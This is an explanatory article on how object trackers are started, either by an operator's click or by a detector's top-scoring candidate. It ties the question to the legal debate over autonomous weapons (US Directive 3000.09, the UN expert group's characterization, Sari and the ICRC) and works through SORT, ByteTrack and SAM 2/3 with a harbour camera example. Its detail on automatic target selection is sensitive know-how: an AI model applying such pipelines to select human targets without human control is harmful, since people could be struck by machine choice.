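# Starting an object tracker from an operator's click or from a detector's top candidate

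## Who selects the target, and why the software matters

Visual object tracking is the task of following one object through a video, given its position in the first image. Many camera systems combine it with object detection, the task of finding every object of certain kinds in a single image. The same combination can be used in a harbour office, a wildlife survey or a weapon. In a weapon, how the program gets the starting position can determine whether a person or a machine chose the target, a question now central to American policy and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

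### Two ways to start a track

Suppose a camera on a harbour wall takes an image of a ferry, a sailing boat and a rowing boat. A *detector* is software that marks objects in one image. It gives each object a box, a class label such as "boat", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that ranks how well the object fits the label. Here it might return the ferry at 0.91, the sailing boat at 0.84 and the rowing boat at 0.47. Someone will normally have set limits on this list beforehand. A *class filter* lists the object types that the program keeps, so a filter set to boats removes a gull or a parked van. A *confidence threshold* is the score below which the program discards a detection. A threshold of 0.5 removes the rowing boat and leaves two candidates.

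A *tracker* is a separate piece of software that follows one object from frame to frame. It cannot start without a *seed*, which is a point, box or outline that identifies the object.

A harbour officer may look at the screen, decide that the sailing boat is the one without a permit, and click on it. This is *operator designation*, in which a person supplies the seed, here with a click. The program could also rank the two remaining detections by score and pass the *top candidate*, the ferry, to the tracker. This is *autonomous selection*, in which software supplies the seed and no person chooses the individual object. Both tracks may then run through identical code, because the tracker needs a seed but no information about its source.

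People also influence autonomous selection. Someone decided that the program should look for boats, set 0.5 as the minimum score, and had the program select the candidate with the highest score. But nobody chose the ferry itself, and a change in the light might have given the sailing boat a higher score. Much of the legal argument is about this difference between choosing a description and choosing a particular object.

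### The American and United Nations definitions

The United States Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes the relevant definitions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended" to attack only those targets, single or in a specific group, that an operator has already chosen. The directive defines the operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role.

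The two categories in this scheme differ in who or what selects the individual target or specific target group. If the harbour program belonged to a weapon, the officer's click would make the weapon semi-autonomous, while the rule that takes the top candidate would make it autonomous. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. In his annotations to the new edition, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads one added passage as ruling out autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography (Scharre, 2023).

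Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, which places them between weapons whose operator selects the target and weapons that select it themselves. The United States treats these missiles as weapons whose operator has a particular target in mind and expects the missile to find it. Sari points out that the situation changes when the user widens the release parameters so that the missile's sensor may pick any member of a class within a search area. The missile then comes closer to selecting its own target, even if its hardware is unchanged.

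The United Nations text came out of a slower process. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which works by consensus, and on 4 September 2026 the group adopted the report of its last three years. (The chair proposed stopping the clock that evening. AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement of 128 countries to the Saturday, 5 September.)

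Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of at least one weapon with technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group prefers the word "characterization" to "definition". Sari quotes the characterization in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!.

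The three verbs are the same as in the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target". Around those verbs, "can" became "is capable of", the reference to loss of life entered the main sentence, and a "functionally integrated combination" was loosened to components "operating together". Sari thinks this last change matters more than the chair allowed. In a network of sensors and weapons, the part that finds a candidate target and the part that confirms it may differ from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon system. A detector on one computer that passes a box to a tracker on another would seem to fit the new wording easily.

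A short clause beneath the main sentence matters more for the harbour program. In December it provided that a system stays within the characterization even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)", so setting the class filter and the threshold does not by itself amount to selecting the target. By the draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari also quotes, the clause had grown to two sentences. The first says that a system still counts as autonomous when a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second adds an exception for cases where the personnel behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

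At the group's last session, delegates argued over where to put the word "specific". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 31 August debate, records Bangladesh's explanation that a "specific group of targets" might let a system pick out individuals within a broader category, while a "group of specific targets" would mean that a human had determined every member. Ireland saw a loophole in the exclusion sentence in any case, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes outdated the longer the system runs and the further it travels. A participant's account in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Pakistan, Brazil and others pressed for the stricter word order and lost. As an example of what they feared, it describes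 a profile of people in khaki shirts with rucksacks and long objects in their hands, which a farmer carrying a tool would match.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to close the gap by reading an understanding into the record shortly before adoption. An automatic United Nations transcript preserves it. He said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that works out for itself which objects within a category to engage still falls within the characterization. He invited comments, and no delegation disputed the point. This is good evidence of what the group meant, but it is an oral statement, and a government that wants the looser reading can still cite the text itself.

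He added that the characterization depends on capability, not on the purpose of the design or the system's main function. The American directive, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. If the harbour office tells its staff always to click but leaves the automatic option in the menu, the program's weapon counterpart looks semi-autonomous by intended use. By capability, the unused option counts toward classing it as autonomous, unless the exclusion sentence exempts the system whenever a person has in fact chosen the target. It is not obvious how that sentence fits with a test of pure capability. This matters in practice because finding out whether an automatic option exists is a different task from finding out whether it ran on a given day.

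### Who picks out the individual object

Sari gives the most detailed recent explanation of why it should matter in law that a person chose the description of a target but not the specific object. He does so in the Exeter paper and in a shorter version, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), which the Lieber Institute at West Point published a week before the experts met. He starts from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to verify that it is aimed at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects.

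Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about a prospective target, judge how reliable that information is, and characterize the target in law, for instance as a military objective. The fourth task is *individuation*, which means confirming that the weapon will strike the same target that was characterized.

He argues that the duty applies to the particular person or object, not to a category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher. He finds the same view in the ICRC's 1958 draft rules, which required that objectives be "duly identified", and in the Norwegian military manual, which refers to locating "the right person". He also finds it in the appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, where the judges considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about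 the specific object attacked.

If a person has preselected the target, people can finish all four tasks before they release the weapon. If the weapon selects the target after release, the operator can still characterize a class of objects as lawful targets, build a profile of that class and set the confidence that a match must reach. But the operator cannot confirm an individual object before the weapon has found one, so individuation has to happen later, and only the machine can do it then.

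Sari illustrates the division of labour between people and software with two Israeli weapons. The Harpy searches an area for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, so its users do not need to know beforehand where any particular radar is. People decided that active hostile radars are military objectives, assembled the library and set the required confidence, and the weapon selects the specific emitter. The SPICE-250 is closer to the harbour camera because it works from images. In one of its modes, the software learns the features of target types before the strike and matches them against what its camera records. Sari considers the machine's share larger here, because visual features stand in for the legally relevant ones. Any detector's confidence score calls for the same caution, since a score of 0.91 for "ferry" is based on the object's appearance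 and does not take into account whose ferry it is or who is on board.

On this account, the timing of target selection also determines when other obligations can be met. Nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage without knowing which object the weapon will hit and what surrounds it. So Sari sees three options for a weapon that selects its target after activation. It can return the decision to a person along with the sensor data, which is slower and, in his view, defeats the purpose. It can make the assessment itself, though he concedes that present systems can't assess proportionality. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, which would make it considerably less useful.

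He concludes that the law should accept that machines may perform part of the verification, provided that the operator can predict how they will do it and account for it afterwards. He does not think machine individuation is unlawful in itself.

### The reply from the Red Cross

The ICRC describes the facts in much the same way. In an earlier statement, its *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), it explained that such a weapon strikes on the basis of a generalized "target profile", so the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target. But the ICRC draws the opposite legal conclusion, that people must make the legal judgements and must do so before activation, because they cannot make them afterwards.

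On this view, a commander need not know which object the weapon will hit, as long as every object it could hit would be a lawful target. In its latest position paper, the ICRC (2026) requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for foreseeable changes in the meantime. The ICRC accepts that this is feasible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

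This is the strongest answer to Sari, because it removes the need for a person to pick out the individual target. If all the boats in a closed basin are enemy warships, it hardly matters which one the detector ranks first. The ICRC acknowledges how narrow that condition is. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and would ban those that target people. The first limit matters because a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and be back in ordinary use by the time the weapon finds it.

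Sari argues that collecting sensor data and testing it against a profile is already part of verification, so the ICRC cannot let a machine do that work and still reserve every determination of lawfulness for people. The ICRC also holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, and that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack so far as feasible. Sari reasons that the machine must then gather that information, because nothing else can do so after activation. He thinks the ICRC's premise, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a result the ICRC itself does not want.

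Another objection to Sari is that the law does not require this much attention to individual objects. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a research body on arms and conflict, reports that lawyers disagree about the phrase "specific military objective" in the rule against indiscriminate attacks, and that some hold that a class of targets can satisfy it (SIPRI, 2023). If they were right, it would be enough for the operator to choose the class. But this interpretation concerns a different rule, and the ice-cream van is still a problem for it, because approval of a class does not extend to an object that the software has put there by mistake.

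The van is also the hardest case for the ICRC's answer. A user who must be certain about every possible strike must also be certain about strikes that follow from a wrong label, and only an area empty of civilian objects or a very short period of activation can give much assurance about those. Sari seems to be right that part of the duty remains after activation, and the ICRC seems to be right that the user's best protection against error is the limits set beforehand. More important here, both accept that when software supplies the seed, no person has chosen the individual object, and both attach legal consequences to that fact.

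### Where the talks stand

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, which some governments had hoped would open negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states that supported this step in September, 70 of them members of the convention. That is a majority of its members, but the convention decides by consensus. On the eve of the decision, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose binding rules, and that Washington proposed to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead.

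The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), states agreed to continue the work for another two years, until 2028, but did not start negotiations on binding rules. The experts had drawn up their elements of an instrument without determining its legal nature, so it could still become a legally binding protocol or a set of recommendations.

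In either form, the distinction between a target that people have determined and one that a system selects is likely to stay, since paragraph 25 depends on it. The group spent far less time on how anyone would check which mode a system is in. A draft of July 2026 did require the operation of these weapons to be traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep that passage. But according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. Those are some of the materials an inspector would ask for first, and even with all of them it may be impossible to rule out that a system has an automatic option. Outside observers have even less evidence, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular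 attack.

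## The pipeline step by step

An inspector checks whether a program has an automatic option by looking for the part that supplies the seed. The harbour camera is a convenient example because it only has to keep one boat in view on an officer's screen. Two boats and a buoy are currently in the frame.

### From the image to the seed

The camera delivers 30 frames a second. In the current frame, the detector gives boat A a score of 0.91. Its box is 80 pixels wide and 40 high, centred 640 pixels from the left edge of the image and 420 from the top. Boat B scores 0.78 and the buoy 0.55.

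A confidence threshold of 0.5 keeps all three detections, and a class filter set to boats removes the buoy. In autonomous selection, the program then applies this rule:

seed = box of the highest-scoring detection that passes the filters

Here that is the box of boat A, even if the boat without a permit is B.

The officer can pick either boat, but a click is only a point, and many trackers need a box. The system can use the detection box that contains the point, so that the click "snaps" to a detection, or the officer can draw a box with the mouse. Suppose the officer draws a box of 88 by 46 pixels that encloses A's detection box. The two boxes share the whole detection box, 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels, and together they cover the whole hand-drawn box, 88 × 46 = 4,048 pixels. Their overlap is therefore 3,200 / 4,048, or 0.79. The officer and the detector have picked the same boat but given the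 tracker different seeds, and only experiments can establish how much that matters for a particular tracker.

### What the tracker computes

The simplest kind of tracker, a plain template tracker, cuts out the part of the first frame inside the seed box and stores it as a template. In the next frame, it compares the template with patches near the boat's last position and moves the box to the best match. It has no detector or list of object types, so it will follow a gull or a reflection as readily as a boat. Engineers now mostly use trackers that learn what to compare, but it is still common to start with a seed and then update repeatedly.

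The arrangement can be written down exactly. Let I₁ be the frame on which the seed arrives, I₂ the next frame, and so on. Let z be the seed, and let sₜ be the tracker's *state* after frame t, meaning everything it has stored at that point, such as the template, the latest box and an estimate of the boat's speed. Then

s₁ = start(I₁, z)

sₜ = update(sₜ₋₁, Iₜ) for every later frame

The program reads the box on the screen from sₜ. Whether z came from a person or from software appears in neither line.

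In one run, the officer clicks on A and the click snaps to A's detection box. In another run over the same frames, the program takes the top candidate, which has the same box. The "start" step therefore receives the same frame and the same seed in both runs. If the tracker is *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, the two runs start in the same state. The "update" step then receives the same inputs in both runs at every frame, so the two tracks are identical and nobody could tell from the track alone which run began with a click.

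Each condition in this argument can fail in practice. The runs must start on the same frame, but if the officer takes 0.8 seconds to click, 24 frames go by, and a boat that moves 2 pixels per frame is 48 pixels further on. The program must also hand over only the seed, but some programs pass the detector's score along with the box. A hand-drawn box has no score, so the programmer must supply a value such as 1, which can indicate where the box came from. Graphics processors also sometimes add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can produce tiny differences even between two automatic runs.

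Meta's Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2) accepts seeds from both sources. It outlines an object and follows it through a video, starting from a click, a box or a *mask* (an outline that marks the object's exact pixels). When Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024, *SAM 2*) built their collection of videos, they had human annotators click on objects. To train the model, they used software that imitated a user and gave the model the object's true mask half of the time, a click inside that mask a quarter of the time, and a box the rest of the time.

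A detector has supplied seeds for SAM 2 as well. To get masks for the first phase of their training data, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, gave a short phrase to an existing detector and passed its boxes to SAM 2, which returned the masks. They used still images, so this demonstrates only the "start" step.

SAM 2 processes points and boxes differently because it has a separate learned embedding for each type of prompt. It therefore receives the form of the seed but not its origin. A point suggests an operator's click, but a program can supply a point as easily as a box.

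### From a hand-drawn box to an automatic start

Between a box that the officer draws and a start without anyone present, there are several arrangements in which person and software share the choice. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has ranked such arrangements for weapons. His scale adapts older research on how people supervise machines, which he covers more fully in his chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016). The short version, which Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, submitted to the Geneva experts, has five levels:

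1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack without a person.

The harbour program has no attack to start, so only the part about choosing carries over. The table applies it to boat A.

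| How the track starts | Who chooses the boat | Box that reaches the tracker | Nearest level in Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freehand box | The officer, from everything visible | 88 by 46 | 1 |
| Click that snaps to a detection | The officer, from what the detector found | 80 by 40 | 1 or 2 |
| Choice from a ranked list | The officer, from detections in order of score | 80 by 40 | 2 |
| Approval of one proposal | Software proposes, the officer accepts or refuses | 80 by 40 | 3 |
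| Start unless vetoed | Software, if the officer does not object in time | 80 by 40 | 4 |
| Start without a person | Software | 80 by 40 | 5 |

All the arrangements except the freehand box give the tracker the same 80 by 40 box. If that box arrives on the same frame, the tracks are identical. To tell level 2 from level 5, an inspector therefore has to look outside the tracker, at the screen, the menus and the code that connects them to the seed.

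The snapping click is hard to classify because the officer points at a boat but can choose only among boats the detector has found. If someone raises the threshold to 0.8, boat B drops off the list and clicking on it does nothing, though the officer could still draw a box around it by hand. Approving a single proposal does not fit neatly into either operator designation or autonomous selection, because software supplies the box but a person accepts the individual boat. With a veto, an officer who stays silent may have agreed or may have been looking elsewhere.

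Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal and accepts level 2 only if the operator has the time and attention to deliberate. He is particularly wary of ranked lists because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and he expects this bias to favour the top item. He rejects the remaining levels, citing for level 3 an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who had to approve the computer's recommendations became markedly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. In the harbour, a hurried officer who sees A at the top of a list may accept it even though the boat without a permit is B. The program would then have a human choice on record, but the software's ranking would have largely determined that choice.

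Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, start from this scale but differ on which levels are acceptable. They also rewrite the last two levels. At their level 4, a supervisor can override the program and abort, and they mention no time limit. Their level 5 adds that the program works towards goals that people set beforehand. They would make levels 1 and 2 the general rule and let states agree on exceptions. The exceptions might include level 3 for targets that people chose at the planning stage, and level 4 for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They agree with Sharkey that level 5 is unacceptable.

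In either version, the levels depend on more than the program's interface. Sharkey's conditions for proper control include awareness of the whole situation, time to think and a way to abort. An officer who draws a freehand box in half a second, without looking at the rest of the harbour, does not meet them. The way a program takes its seed therefore limits how much control a person can have, but does not guarantee that the person exercises it.

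### Trackers that follow every boat

So far, an operator's click or a detector's top candidate has started the tracker on one boat. Multi-object trackers instead take the detector's list on every frame and start a track on each new object, because they are meant to follow everything of a given kind.

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) built SORT, the standard early example, to track pedestrians in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. They kept only detections of people with a probability above 50 per cent. On each frame, SORT predicts where every existing track should be, assuming the object keeps its speed. It then pairs the predictions with new detections so that their total overlap is as large as possible. A Kalman filter corrects each paired track by combining the prediction with the detection according to how uncertain each is. A detection that overlaps too little with every existing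 track starts a new track.

SORT stores seven numbers for each object: the horizontal and vertical position of the centre, the area of the box, its ratio of width to height, and the speeds at which the first three change. If the harbour office adapted SORT to boats, A's detection box would give the starting state

(640, 420, 3,200, 2, 0, 0, 0)

The speeds are zero because a single frame contains no information about movement, and SORT marks them as highly uncertain. If a programmer let the officer start a track by hand, a box of 88 by 46 pixels around the same centre would give

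(640, 420, 4,048, 1.91, 0, 0, 0)

None of the seven numbers in the state records the source of the box. The difference in area would also shrink once the detector found A again, because each matched detection moves the state towards the detector's box.

*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tracker that makes better use of doubtful detections. The tracker divides detections at a default score of 0.6, which puts boats A and B above the line and the buoy below it. High-scoring detections can continue a track or start one, but low-scoring detections can only continue an existing track, so the buoy would not start one even without a class filter. If A passes behind a mast and its score drops to 0.4, a tracker with a plain threshold of 0.5 discards the detection and may lose the boat. ByteTrack can still match the detection to A's track because the box is where the tracker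 predicted it would be.

Researchers still build on both designs. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, a 2025 survey, gives SORT's procedure line by line, including the step that creates a track for each unmatched detection. *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025), a comparison of five trackers on small, fast-moving objects, treats SORT as the foundation of the designs it reviews.

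In such a program, A becomes track 1 and B becomes track 2 without any action by the officer. SORT first puts new tracks through a probationary period, in which further detections have to confirm them. The officer then clicks inside A's box, and the program stores the number 1 as the boat to keep on the screen. In automatic operation, the program could instead store the number of the track with the highest score. Both tracks already exist by then, and the choice between them doesn't change either one.

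This changes what the formal argument covers, because the tracks now depend on the frames and the detector's settings, and the choice of a boat happens afterwards in a separate part of the program. The set of tracks can be the same whether an officer clicks on B or a program picks A. Code that starts tracks from detections is therefore poor evidence of autonomous selection, since a traffic counter contains the same code and selects nothing. The code that writes the number of the chosen track is better evidence of how the selection was made.

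### When the tracker loses the boat

A tug now passes in front of boat A and briefly hides it from the camera. What happens next depends on the kind of tracker. In some designs, software makes a new choice of which object to track after the officer has already chosen one.

A plain template tracker may drift onto the tug, or stop when no patch resembles the template closely enough. If it doesn't search the whole image, it usually needs a new seed, which is a box supplied by another click from the officer or by another part of the program. Even a program without a detector could get this seed automatically, from software that looks for movement or from a radar position.

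Around 2010, Zdenek Kalal, Krystian Mikolajczyk and Jiri Matas developed TLD (Tracking-Learning-Detection), an influential answer to this problem. A user draws a box around one object, and a short-term tracker follows it from frame to frame. Meanwhile, a second component learns from the video what the object looks like and searches each frame for it. When the tracker fails and the search finds a convincing match, the program restarts the tracker there without a person approving the match. The search looks only for the object the user marked, though, not for boats in general.

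SORT and ByteTrack rely on position instead. Bewley and colleagues set SORT to drop a track after one frame without a detection, so an object that reappears gets a new number. If the officer had chosen track 1, that choice would no longer refer to any track. Zhang and colleagues set ByteTrack to keep a lost track for 30 frames, which is one second of harbour video.

Suppose A was moving to the right at 2 pixels per frame and the tug hides it for 27 frames. If A keeps its speed, the prediction is still on the boat when it reappears, and track 1 continues. But if A stopped just as the tug covered it, the prediction is 54 pixels too far to the right. The predicted box and A's actual box share a strip 26 pixels wide, which is 26 × 40 = 1,040 pixels. Together they cover 2 × 3,200 − 1,040 = 5,360 pixels, so their overlap is 0.19. ByteTrack rejects matches below 0.2, so A becomes a new track with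 a new number. If another boat, C, comes out from behind the tug where the program expected A, its box can match the prediction. Track 1 then follows C, although the officer clicked on A.

Researchers call these errors *identity switches*. SORT produced 1,001 of them on the 11 test videos that Bewley and colleagues used. In a later comparison on different videos, Zhang and colleagues counted 291 for SORT and 159 for their own method. Many of these videos showed crowds of pedestrians, and a harbour with a few boats should cause far fewer switches. Still, a track number identifies an object less reliably than it appears to on the screen.

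Other programs make the second selection as a separate step. After losing the boat, they run the detector again and apply a rule to its list of candidates. Suppose the tug still covers part of A, so A now scores 0.74 and B scores 0.86. A rule that takes the top candidate moves the track to B. A rule that takes the candidate nearest to A's last position may return to A, as may a rule that compares colour and shape with earlier frames. The cautious option is to display both candidates and wait for the officer to choose. Under the first rule, the program starts with operator designation but continues with autonomous selection, because no person chose B.

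The formula needs only a small addition to cover these cases. Let Dₜ be the detector's list for frame t. The later states then follow

sₜ = update(sₜ₋₁, Iₜ, Dₜ)

Two runs with the same seed still produce the same track, as long as the detector and its settings are the same and nobody clicks again. But the object at the end of the track may no longer be the one the person chose at the beginning. For a weapon, this matters for the exclusion in the United Nations text, which applies when people have determined the specific target. A click on A is weak support for that exclusion if the software could switch to B.

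### Clicks and words in one network

In the newest general-purpose models, the detector and the tracker are no longer separate programs. SAM 2 is a step in this direction. It keeps a memory of recent frames and of frames on which it received a prompt. When the only prompt is a mask on the first frame, that frame stays in memory for the whole video. Another part of the network estimates whether the object is visible. The model can therefore find a boat again after a tug has passed in front of it, because it can still compare new frames with the operator's original prompt.

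If the officer clicks on A's wheelhouse, the click could mean the wheelhouse or the whole boat, so SAM 2 produces several masks. If no further click resolves the ambiguity, it continues with the mask that has the best estimated fit. The software therefore decides the extent of the object at the point the officer chose. When the model loses an object, a person can select it again with another click. In an example from Ravi and colleagues, a single click is enough to recover a lost object because the model still has the earlier frames in memory.

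SAM 3, which Meta published in November 2025, also lets a user enter a short noun phrase such as "boat". The model then looks for every matching object, outlines it and follows it. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a change from relying on a person to indicate a location to searching the image for a concept. On each frame, a detector inside the model looks for matches, and the model starts tracks on those that no existing track covers. In this respect, SAM 3 is more like SORT than like SAM 2. A boat that enters the harbour later gets its own track without a click.

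SAM 3 scores an object by multiplying two estimates: how likely it is that the image contains a boat, and how well the object matches if it does. With 0.95 for the first and 0.96 for the second, boat A would score 0.91. When a user instead points to an object in a single frame, the model sets the first estimate to 1, on the assumption that the user knows the object is there. It would do the same for a point that came from software, because the setting depends on the type of prompt.

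Carion and colleagues also describe how SAM 3 keeps false tracks off the screen. By default, it delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second of harbour video. Over that window, it gives a new track +1 for each frame in which a detection matches it and −1 for each frame without a match, then removes the track if the sum is negative. If the detector takes a reflection for a boat in 5 of 16 frames, the track scores 5 − 11 = −6 and is removed. The software therefore makes another decision about which objects to follow before the officer sees anything.

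Detections still affect a track after it starts. On every 16th frame, SAM 3 checks whether a detection overlaps a track by at least 0.8 and whether both have scores above 0.8. If so, it restarts the tracker for that object from the detector's mask. Boat A, with a score of 0.91, could qualify, but boat B's score of 0.78 is just too low. The high overlap makes it unlikely that this step will move a track to another boat, so it is closer to refreshing the track's starting mask than to selecting an object again. Another rule applies when the boxes of a track and its best-matching detection overlap by less than 0.85. If a track kept the officer's loose box, with its overlap of 0.79, this rule would replace it with the detector's box. Carion and colleagues state no lower limit for this overlap, which might make it easier for a track to jump between boats in a crowded harbour.

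A box around boat A can also have two meanings in SAM 3. It can mean "follow this boat", as it does in SAM 2, or it can serve as an example, in which case the model outlines every boat in the picture. In the second case, the officer has only shown the model what kind of object to find, and hasn't chosen an individual boat.

A typed description can also blur the distinction. "Boat" covers both A and B, so someone or something still has to choose between them. "Red boat" may fit only A, but the officer might have typed it while looking at A or an hour earlier with no particular boat in mind. The program receives the same two words either way, much as a homing missile may have the same hardware whether or not its user has a particular target in view.

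These models are also becoming fast enough for live video. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), the March 2026 update can process up to 16 objects together, and it raises the speed from 16 to 32 frames a second on a single high-end graphics processor for videos with a medium number of objects. That would keep up with the harbour camera, although such a processor is far larger than anything a small camera carries. Meta also describes SAM 3 Agent, in which a person states a general aim in a longer request and a language model proposes phrases to describe the object. The model examines the resulting masks and tries other phrases until the result fits the request.

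In the instructions for SAM 3 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, a program starts a video search by sending a request that contains a frame number and a text. An example in third-party documentation, Mintlify's *video requests*, puts the word "person" and the coordinates of a point in the same request. Neither example has an entry for who wrote the text or produced the point. Neither is a complete list of what a request may contain, but both are consistent with the formal claim that the model can work without that information. If anything records whether the officer clicked, it is most likely the program that sent the request.

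## What thresholds, class filters and auto-lock flags reveal

The program that sends the request to the tracker usually has a settings file or menu that an inspector can read without studying the code. Three settings seem to bear on who chose boat A: the confidence threshold, the class filter and the *auto-lock flag*, which lets the program start a track without an operator's input. A setting helps the inspector only if it is a *trace*, something more likely under one mode than the other. Companies that sell tracking cameras for lecture halls and car parks publish manuals covering both modes, so this can be checked against real settings.

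### The confidence threshold

Ultralytics, the company behind a widely used family of detectors called YOLO, names this setting `conf` and gives it a default of 0.25. When the software displays an image, it draws a box around each detection that passes and prints the label and score beside it, unless the user turns this off. In the harbour, the default would keep both boats and the buoy, and the officer would see three boxes. A program in which a person makes every choice therefore has good use for a threshold, since without one the screen could fill with faint false detections. (Ultralytics caps the list at 300 per image.)

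The threshold can even affect the officer more than it affects the software. A value of 0.8 stops the officer from clicking on boat B but leaves A as the top candidate. For a given list of detections with highest score p and threshold τ, autonomous selection follows this rule:

if p ≥ τ, select the top candidate; if p < τ, select nothing

Changing τ can prevent a selection, but it can't move the selection to a different object.

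An unusually high threshold might still suggest automatic seeding. Suppose the harbour is empty and the detector gives a reflection a score of 0.4. An officer would ignore the box, but a program with a threshold of 0.25 would follow the reflection. Developers can leave the threshold low if they rely on an officer to ignore such mistakes, but they have a reason to raise it if they take the person out.

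But it is hard to say what counts as an unusually high threshold. Many trackers have a separate threshold for starting a new track when a detection matches no existing track. In BoxMOT, an open-source collection, the default for one common tracker is 0.6. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, sets it at 0.7 for a tracker of the same type. An inspector who compared 0.7 with the 0.25 that Ultralytics uses for detection would think it remarkably high, although it may be only the default for a different component. The threshold for starting a track also applies whether or not an officer later picks one of the tracks.

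Automatic programs can have low thresholds too. In one of its tracking examples, Ultralytics lowers `conf` to 0.1, well below its default for detection. Trackers such as ByteTrack use weak detections, so a program that follows everything it finds may need more of them than one that only draws boxes for a person to see.

Developers can also screen out false detections by time. Axis, a maker of network cameras, lets users of its automatic tracking exclude objects that last less than a set time, from 1 to 5 seconds. At the harbour camera's 30 frames a second, the shortest setting would remove a reflection that lasted 20 frames, whatever its score. Some automatic modes choose a target without ranking objects by score. When several things move at once, one Axis camera follows the area with the most movement. A Canon camera gives priority to the first moving object it detects, according to a manual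 reposted on ManualsLib.

Testing whether thresholds indicate how tracks are started would require comparing them across many installations whose start mode is already known. Without that comparison, a high threshold is at most a slight reason to look for an automatic start elsewhere in the program, and it doesn't determine whether the operator or the detector may start a track.

### The class filter

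Ultralytics' class filter, `classes`, is empty by default, so the detector returns every type of object it can detect. A harbour office would probably set it to boats in either mode, to keep gulls and buoys off the officer's screen or to stop the software from following them.

Bosch's security cameras are a good example because they offer both modes in one product. Bosch's *Intelligent Tracking with FW 8.7* (2023) describes an Auto mode, in which the camera follows any object that has triggered an alarm, and a Click mode, in which it follows a detected object that the user clicks on. The version that uses deep learning takes its classes from whichever analysis package is available. With the traffic package, they are person, bicycle, motorbike, car, bus and truck. The list describes what the camera can recognize, and it is the same whether the user has chosen Auto or Click. (Bosch would not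 recommend these cameras for the harbour, since it notes that tracking with its moving models does not work on water.)

It can be hard to tell from the class filter what the software looks for. Ultralytics stores the classes as numbers, and their meaning depends on the names that come with the detector. If an exported detector has lost its metadata, the software reports only "class0", "class1" and so on, unless the user supplies a list of names. An inspector who has only the settings file might learn that the program keeps detections of class 8 but not what class 8 is.

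A filter can be so narrow that it specifies individuals rather than a type. Panasonic's *Integrated Software Operation Manual (Auto Tracking Function)* describes tracking software for studio and lecture cameras that can recognize faces. An operator can select one person's face from a list, and the software begins tracking when it detects that face. The software supplies the seed, but the operator has already chosen whom to track. With another option, people choose only which faces are in the database, and the software looks for any of them, giving priority to the face with the lowest number if several are present.

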